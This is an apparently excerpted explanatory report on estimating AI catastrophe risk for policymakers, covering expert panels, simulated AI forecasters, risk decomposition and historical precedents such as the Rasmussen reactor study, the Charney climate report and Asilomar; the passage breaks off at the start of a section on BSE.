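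Replacing the panel with AI forecasters is harder to justify. Their track records come from predicting events a few months away, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to a disaster in 2035 any better than people's does. Using a company's model to decide whether that company needs a licence also creates a conflict of interest. Comparing models from several developers would help, although models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

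### Simulated expert panels

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) go further in *Scalable Delphi* and simulate the whole panel, using a language model as the facilitator and as several experts with different specialities. They note that a Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months.

To test the accuracy of such estimates, Lorenz and Fritz used published success rates for AI systems on three sets of computer security tasks. They hid one result at a time, showed five simulated experts the others, and averaged the experts' estimates of the missing figure from a single round. When two leading models simulated the experts, the correlation between estimates and actual results ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the mean of the remaining results. When the researchers removed the names of the systems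 and tests, the estimates became almost useless. Their accuracy therefore depended on information the models had learned about the systems, not just on patterns in the numbers.

The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. An official who needs a range of outcomes to prepare for would have to get it from another source.

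They also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that human experts had completed, on malware, ransomware and melting ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on long-range forecasts and on counts with no natural upper limit. The human panels were also least certain about these two kinds of quantity, and the number of deaths in an AI disaster belongs to both.

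Simulated panels may also be weakest where experts disagree, which matters because officials seldom need help finding out what experts agree on. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with a panel of leading economists on 885 statements about the economy. The models usually leaned the same way as the economists when the economists agreed, but did systematically worse when they were divided.

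A simulated panel is more useful as a rehearsal for a human one. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts consistently differed from the human ones on one question. Lorenz and Fritz read the simulated experts' reasons and found that the question's wording was ambiguous. A clearer version produced consistent estimates. An analyst could test all the questions this way before asking busy people to spend two days on them.

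### Breaking a disaster into testable steps

If a record of short-range forecasts can't validate an estimate for 2035, an analyst can split the disaster into steps and test experts on those. In an attack on hospitals, for example, the steps might be that criminals obtain a capable model, the model finds a flaw in the hospitals' software, and the hospitals fail to stop the attack in time. Seed questions could cover the second step fairly well, because laboratories already measure how often models find such flaws.

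Researchers have not settled how to build these risk models for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, security, governance and risk analysis. They point out that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on what these methods are. They also note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts for each part of a model. Seed questions could help with this for the measurable parts.

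A more basic problem is that experts may not be able to list all the steps. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this isn't true of general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. Suppose a panel identifies five routes to disaster and correctly puts their combined chance at 2%. If a sixth route that nobody has thought of has a 3% chance, the true risk is about 5%. The experts could answer every seed question about the first five routes perfectly, and nobody could tell from their scores that the total was too low.

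## Probabilities of catastrophe that cannot be checked

Experts estimate the total probability of catastrophe even though no panel can list every route to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the latest estimates from LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, who answered between 19 May and 10 June. For each of two scenarios, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median estimates.

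| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts agreed in their written reasons that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe.

The experts think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then. The official asked about more than a thousand deaths before 2035, which must be less likely, so the adviser's answer of 50% is well above what the median expert's forecasts imply.

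### The study of 272 experts

A larger study produced much higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed only two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, a realistic bar for a young field. They rated whichever of 24 risks they knew about, dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability they gave to catastrophic harm for four of the risks they rated most severe.

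| Risk | Carrying on as now (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The Delphi study put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as now. LEAP's median estimate for 2030 was 1% or less, but the two studies define catastrophe differently. In the Delphi study, it could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy, so someone who expected an expensive wave of fraud could give a high number without expecting anyone to die. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can pull upwards, while LEAP reports medians.

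Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The participants were risk specialists with no forecasting record, and some had nominated themselves, which may have attracted the most worried people. Participants may have imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic". The risks overlap, so adding their probabilities would not give a valid total. The intervals show only how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts, and leave out any bias the whole group shares.

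### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures when they concern human extinction. They make their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so it must be able to justify any probability it relies on.
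2. A probability can be justified by past cases, by a reliable theory, or by the forecaster's record.
3. No past cases resemble extinction caused by AI.
4. No tested theory predicts it.
5. Nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events so rare and distant.
6. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities and think forecasts of AI's progress on specific tasks can help policymakers. They object to guesses presented as if they were measurements. Even after months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

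Governments have to justify inaction too. The public can reasonably ask why a government left people exposed to a danger that many specialists had warned about.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree. Human extinction has no precedent, but the official is asking about a thousand deaths, and there are records of past cyberattacks, industrial accidents and hospital failures. Their objection is therefore weaker for smaller disasters.

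Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk of an asteroid catastrophe. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the outcome depends on inventions and governance. The best available reply is that analysts can model and test parts of the problem, though this doesn't validate the overall probability.

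### How many forecasts it takes to tell 1% from 0.1%

The claim about forecasting skill is the hardest to answer. Suppose two researchers forecast the same list of unrelated possible disasters, and one gives each a 1% chance while the other gives each 0.1%. An analyst would need about 630 possible disasters on the list to identify the better forecaster with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever one it is. The analyst would expect about six to occur if 1% is right and fewer than one if 0.1% is right, and could favor the 1% forecast if three or more occurred.

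Getting 630 answers at the pace of the 2022 tournament would take about 50 years, and every question would have to be about a rare event.

Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one researcher gives each possible disaster a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 1%. Each time a disaster doesn't happen, the first researcher's score is better by about 0.0001. When one does happen, the second researcher's score is better by about 0.018, which cancels the first researcher's advantage from about 180 questions where no disaster happened.

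Ordinary track records are even less help, because they contain few rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take about a trillion questions to show with the Brier score that the other forecaster is better. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally and about 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than any human forecaster could answer.

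This result doesn't favour low estimates over high ones, since a sceptic who says one in a million has no better record on such events than a researcher who says 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because worried people are more likely to enter the field and some scoring rules penalise underestimates of rare events very heavily. They leave possible underestimates aside because they think whoever proposes a restriction has to justify it. An official can reject this view of the burden of proof without disputing the arithmetic.

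### Deciding without a number

A policy decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a licensing law is worth passing only if the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. An official who rejects the law because nobody knows the chance makes the same decision as one who is sure it is below 1%. If the official states an estimate, other people can at least dispute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Better hospital security is one example, since hospitals face attacks with or without AI. But a licensing law has real drawbacks, and the official still has to vote on it. One reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can forecast the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader added that policies should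 also help if the risk turns out to be high.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that governments often regulate risks they can't fully quantify. It describes the "maximin" rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, but applies it only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial". Without that condition, maximin would also justify spending heavily on defence against alien invasion. The rule itself doesn't use probabilities, but deciding whether a risk is nontrivial requires at least a rough estimate of its probability.

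Another reader pointed out that a single probability of an AI disaster includes a guess about what governments will do, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. If everyone expects governments to divert a dangerous asteroid, they will put the chance of an impact close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the diversion. The official needs two estimates, one with the licensing law and one without it. The Delphi study's two scenarios are a step in that direction, but "pragmatic efforts" is too vague to represent any particular law.

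Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position while still expecting AI to bring great changes. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the same name, they argue that AI risk probabilities have no foundation like the accident data insurers use, and that governments should make gathering evidence a goal in itself. In their 2026 essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, also for the Knight Institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but argue that it needs a stronger justification than responses to proven harm do. They warn that licensing could give governments lasting control over what people may build and publish. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grids withstand attacks.

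In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan say they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They plan to test regularly how well AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of its effects. Kapoor also agrees on some policies with people who expect much faster change. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which he wrote with some of the people who wrote AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, supports independent audits, openness from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Officials could adopt such measures without first settling the probability of extinction.

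### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

An official who wants a number can make it easier to check by asking for its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for attacks that use AI. Analysts choose a scenario and estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attempt into steps and use past cases to estimate the chance of completing each step without AI. Experts then estimate how these figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

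Linking experts' risk estimates to AI test scores lets analysts update the estimates when a new model comes out, without consulting the experts again. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts about one step, in which a criminal group creates malware and installs it at a large company. They told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve even the hardest problems on a security test called Cybench.

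The wide range at the top came mostly from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought criminals often lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The other thought the test's neat puzzles had little to do with the messy work of a real attack. For the second-hardest problem, three experts in the first group gave 55% to 60%, and two in the other gave 33%. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who misread the question, so the figures are very rough. But an experiment could settle the disagreement by giving some testers an AI system and comparing their success with that of testers without one.

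*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the AI of the time increased the modeled risk. Nine human experts used the IDEA protocol to produce estimates for one scenario, and AI systems playing experts supplied the rest. The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

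The table gives estimates for the earlier example of an attack on hospitals, covering the years before 2035, and adds a fourth step for the deaths. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Estimate | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals get a capable model without safeguards | 40% | Police intelligence |
| It finds a serious flaw in software that many hospitals use | 50% | Tests on copies of the software |
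| The attack disables the hospitals before they fix the flaw | 25% | Security drills |
| The disruption kills more than a thousand people | 20% | Death rates in past hospital outages |

Multiplying the four gives the chance of disaster by this route:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%

Errors multiply as well. If every estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true chance is about five times as high (1.5⁴), or 5.1%. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the true chance is 0.2%. Modest errors in the steps can produce a 25-fold range in the result. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the result will typically be off by a factor of about 2.25. But someone who overrates AI's abilities will probably overrate them at several steps, so the errors are probably related.

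The steps can also depend on one another. Suppose half of the criminal groups are skilled, with a 90% chance of finding a flaw and a 45% chance of then disabling the hospitals. The other half have chances of 10% and 5%. The averages are 50% and 25%, as in the table, and multiplying them gives a 12.5% chance of completing both steps. The correct figure is 20.5%, because the groups that find flaws are mostly the skilled ones. The correction raises the estimated chance of disaster from 1% to 1.6%. An analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating how likely the third step is for groups that have completed the second.

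Splitting the problem gives the official separate estimates to correct, though the final 1% still can't be tested. If tests next year show that the chance of finding a flaw is 90% instead of 50%, the total rises to 1.8%. Murray and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's predictions with actual losses. If it predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and yearly losses barely change, something in the model is wrong. They tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve estimates they sent him, and he objected to all three.

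Splitting a risk into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with tests, but each further split risks leaving out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the whole. If experts picture different attacks at different steps, the product of their estimates describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and they keep a step whole if good data exist on its outcome. Their models assign no probability to unlisted routes and probably underestimate risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

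### Reporting more than one number

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the strength of the evidence for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are known to be blank, so as many as 4/6 could have stars, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance and would vanish if you saw the other three sides.

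Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He converts the three parts into a probability with the formula

probability = C / (C + N)

Suppose one adviser's three parts are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5, and another's are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The formula gives 2% for the first and 50% for the second. Both advisers see equally little evidence that a disaster is coming, but the first sees much more evidence against one. The official could ask the first adviser what that evidence is, which would be more useful than hearing both repeat their probabilities.

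To find this out, the official only has to add two questions to the usual one about probability:

- How strong is the evidence that this will happen?
- How strong is the evidence that it won't?

The answers are harder to use in calculations. The formula ignores the part assigned to ignorance, so an adviser who assigns 0.001 to disaster, 0.003 to no disaster and 0.996 to ignorance gets a 25% probability of disaster based on almost no evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%. The adviser's Belief of 0.1% and Plausibility of 99.7% form a range too wide to rule out much.

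Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are unsure about the rest, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, a standard rule gives 4%. Both calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI safety researchers seldom have. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. He concedes that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. His two questions are worth asking even without the calculations.

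The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a simpler way of separating a probability from the evidence for it. It uses fixed terms for likelihood, where "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. It rates confidence in a finding separately, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. When confidence is low, it often gives no likelihood.

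Narayanan and Kapoor point to similar work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who explain why two identical risk estimates can call for different policies. They distinguish between the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate could change as new information arrives. An adviser on the licensing bill might write, "I estimate the risk at about 5% by 2035. My confidence is low because there is little direct evidence, informed people's estimates range from below 1% to 50%, and next year's security tests could double or halve mine." The official would then know to ask for a new estimate after those tests.

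Some advisers may do better to leave the number out. A forum post, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, observes that many people dismiss anyone who states a confident probability about the distant future, however good the reasoning. ("Knightian" uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that people can't reliably put into numbers.) Such listeners may take an adviser more seriously if the adviser says there are few plausible ways for things to go well and describes them. The official can examine each one, but has to guess how likely the adviser thinks each is.

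Whichever format advisers use, officials may mistake low confidence for low risk. "5%, low confidence" means that the true risk could be well below 5% or well above it. An official who treats it as a reason to relax is ignoring the possibility that the risk is higher.

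## How earlier young fields advised governments

Like people in AI safety today, members of some earlier fields had to advise governments before gaining much experience. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, governments sought advice on reactor meltdowns, carbon dioxide, gene splicing, a new cattle disease, and a volcano with no recorded eruptions. Many of the advisers were senior in a related field, but hardly any had long experience of the specific danger. Enough time has passed to compare much of their advice with what happened.

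### Reactor safety

In 1957, a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Commission wanted to show that such an accident was very unlikely, but nobody knew how to calculate the probability. Some experts refused to guess, because a guess would suggest that the number could be known (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

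Two attempts in the mid-1960s to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident did little better. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), one used operating data and concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. The other relied partly on judgment and put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The Commission's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

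In 1972 the Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. Rasmussen knew reactors well, but nobody had experience estimating the risk of a whole nuclear plant. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who interviewed him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" About 60 people worked on the study over three years, and it cost about $4 million.

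Nuclear safety analysts split accidents into steps. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that route leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years.

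Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts understates the risk if one fault can disable several parts at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose two backup pumps each fail one time in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if careless maintenance also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is about 11 times as high.

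The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called the Rasmussen report, put the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For accidents that would kill people, it estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, and its death tolls by a factor of four.

Insiders had long assumed that the chance of a serious accident was about one in a million, so they were surprised when Rasmussen's team found that meltdowns were roughly 50 times as likely as that. Most meltdowns, however, would do little harm outside the plant. The main dangers were less dramatic than engineers had expected, and included small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

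The public heard a more comforting message from the study's executive summary, which compared nuclear accidents with other disasters and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Wellock traces these comparisons to James Ramey, a commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations. The comparisons put well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, beside estimates that nobody had been able to check.

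After complaints in Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of putting numbers on common-cause failures. The study was overprecise, to use the term applied to individual experts. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

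Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever give much confidence that the risk of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 67 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, and the support for the difference came entirely from the model.

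The reviewers also found that the NRC had handled criticism of the draft badly, that the calculations were very hard to follow, and that the executive summary described the study poorly. The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Staff could keep using the study to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

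Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, cooling water escaped, and the operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human errors could destroy a reactor, though it had not foreseen that exact sequence and had studied a reactor of a different design. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect these risks. Rasmussen's team had also correctly predicted that the plant's containment would hold back most of the radioactivity after an accident of this kind.

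The accident is weaker evidence about Rasmussen's headline estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. About 50 plants were running in 1975, so the US total had probably reached about 400 reactor-years by March 1979. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2%. If the true rate was five times higher, the chance was about 10%. One partial meltdown therefore favours the higher rate by about five to one, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

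Later evidence was more favorable to the study. Bartel reports that a 1990 assessment of five plants, which used 15 more years of data, reached similar results and found the plants somewhat safer. Robert Budnitz, one of Lewis's reviewers, told an NRC audience in 2015 that Rasmussen's frequencies were "more or less right". But the 1978 reviewers had also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima plant.

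The study's ranking of dangers proved to be its most useful part, and the NRC could have acted on it without trusting the overall risk estimate. An official can use a risk model for AI in the same way. If theft of a company's AI model ranks among the leading routes to disaster in several versions of the risk model, better security is worth considering even if nobody believes the overall probability.

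### How nuclear regulators changed the way they ask

Rasmussen's team needed experts' judgments wherever data were missing. In an interview in *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke credits the team with publishing the raw answers, which showed how much the experts disagreed. But he calls the way the team then chose which distributions to use "rather inscrutable."

For the 1990 assessment, the NRC's contractors designed a formal procedure. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, explain that earlier criticism had shown the need for clear principles, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases, and documenting everything. Analysts recorded each expert's reasons and gave every expert equal weight. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* calls the procedure one of the assessment's major contributions. European and American regulators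 ran joint panels in the 1990s, and the Europeans' work on them helped standardise Cooke's method of scoring experts on seed questions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes a ten-step process. Experts work from a shared set of data, practise giving probabilities, and defend their judgments at workshops while independent reviewers watch. The process aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of what the technical community believes. The Commission did not make scoring experts its standard practice.

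Cooke and Goossens call this aim a census, as distinct from finding the most accurate experts. They illustrate what it can mean by quoting earlier NRC guidance on earthquakes. Under this guidance, if one member of a panel of five holds an unusual view, the analyst may give that person a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, because few others in the field agree. On the panel of five AI safety researchers whose estimates ran from 0.1% to 50%, giving the highest estimate a weight of 1/100 would cut the mean from 13.2% to 4.5%.

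A census of expert opinion makes sense in an old field, where most specialists have had time to examine an unusual idea and reject it. In a young field, the researcher with the unusual idea may be the only one who has studied the question, and people who think alike may be over-represented because of who chose to enter the field. An official surveying expert opinion on AI would also have to decide whose opinions to count, since AI safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers give very different answers.

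The NRC warns licensing reviewers against using their own judgment to fill gaps in a company's evidence on the most critical safety systems. They should instead ask the company for the missing information.

### Carbon dioxide and the Charney report

In 1979 the White House's science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Several had studied the atmosphere or the oceans for decades, but computer models of the whole climate were new. Researchers had published the first three-dimensional simulation of doubled carbon dioxide only four years earlier.

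In the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), Charney's group asked only what would happen if the carbon dioxide level doubled. They explained that future levels depend partly on human society, which they did not consider themselves competent to predict. They estimated that a doubling would cause about 3°C of warming, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C.

The range came largely from two models. Forster, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) note that these were the world's first two global climate models. Syukuro Manabe's model gave about 2°C, and James Hansen's gave about 4°C. Manabe later recalled that Charney chose half a degree as a reasonable margin of error, subtracted it from the lower figure and added it to the higher one.

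The group didn't make clear how confident it was in this range. In statistics, half of all errors are larger than the probable error. If the group meant the term literally and errors follow a bell curve, there was a 50% chance that the true warming lay outside 1.5 to 4.5°C and about a 9% chance that carbon dioxide would cool the planet. The group can't have believed that, so it was probably using the term loosely. A policymaker reading the report couldn't tell whether the range was meant to contain the true value half the time or nearly always.

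Charney's estimate has held up well. The IPCC gave the same range as recently as 2013 and called it "likely". The table compares Charney's range with the IPCC's 2021 figures.

| Source | Best estimate | Range | Stated chance that the range contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney's group, 1979 | 3°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Unclear |
| IPCC, 2021, "likely" | 3°C | 2.5 to 4°C | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021, "very likely" | 3°C | 2 to 5°C | At least 90% |

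The best estimate did not change in 42 years. The IPCC's "likely" range is half as wide as Charney's, but its "very likely" range is just as wide and half a degree higher. Nobody has yet observed the full warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so Charney's range can only be compared with better estimates. These later estimates draw on much more than models, including records of past climates and of warming since the nineteenth century.

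Luck may have helped, since a range based on two models could easily have been wrong. But Charney's group started from basic physics, worked through simpler calculations, and used the large models to refine and extend the results. So they could defend the range even to someone who distrusted the models.

AI safety researchers can address the same kind of question as the group did. An official could ask, "If a freely downloadable model can find serious flaws in hospital software, how many successful attacks should we expect in the following year?" Specialists in AI and security can then concentrate on what they know, without predicting whether companies will release such a model or whether the government will stop them. The official still needs someone else to estimate those two things for a complete forecast.

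The US government responded mainly by asking for more studies. Congress requested a comprehensive review in 1980, and in the meantime the National Academies re-examined Charney's questions in a second assessment. According to the foreword to the 1979 report, oceans would delay visible warming, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Charney's group had produced a good estimate and presented it honestly, but this did not lead to early action. The group had also not been asked what action to take, or what it would cost.

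### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, asked for restrictions on their own research. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford first made such DNA in 1972. Berg had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

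In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main method for copying foreign DNA in bacteria. They had about two years' practice and were among the most experienced people in the world on this subject.

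The letter gave no probabilities. It described the concern as based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and said that the pause would delay worthwhile experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They disagreed about the size of the danger, and some now opposed restrictions, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. Most agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Researchers would do riskier work in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and would postpone the most dangerous experiments.

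The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were mandatory for laboratories that took NIH money and voluntary for companies. Some local governments wanted more control. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT that summer. It appointed a panel of residents without expertise in the subject, who heard evidence for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

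Biologists got evidence quickly because they could test some of their fears. In a high-security laboratory, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Infectious disease specialists also concluded that the weakened laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign DNA. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

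In *Nature* in 2008, Berg wrote that researchers had since done countless experiments without a reported incident. This could mean that the experiments were safe all along or that the precautions worked. After 1979, researchers did far more experiments under much looser rules and still had no known disaster, which favors the first explanation. Most of the early fears were probably exaggerated, and Watson came to regret signing the letter.

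An exaggerated fear can still justify a precaution that is temporary and does little harm. The pause lasted seven months, and an advisory committee could loosen the guidelines as results came in. Recovering a dangerous bacterium after it escaped would have been much harder than running an experiment late. But the same argument could support a pause on almost any new technology, so officials also need to ask what harm a pause would do and which test results would end it.

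Critics of Asilomar objected that biologists had set the terms of their own regulation. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety, where biologists knew most. Some participants also soon had financial interests in the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

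### Britain and mad cow disease

British vets identified a new brain disease in cattle in November 1986. They named it bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE, because it left the brain full of tiny holes, like a sponge. By 1988 it was spreading fast, probably through feed made from the remains of other animals, and the government asked four scientists whether it could harm people.

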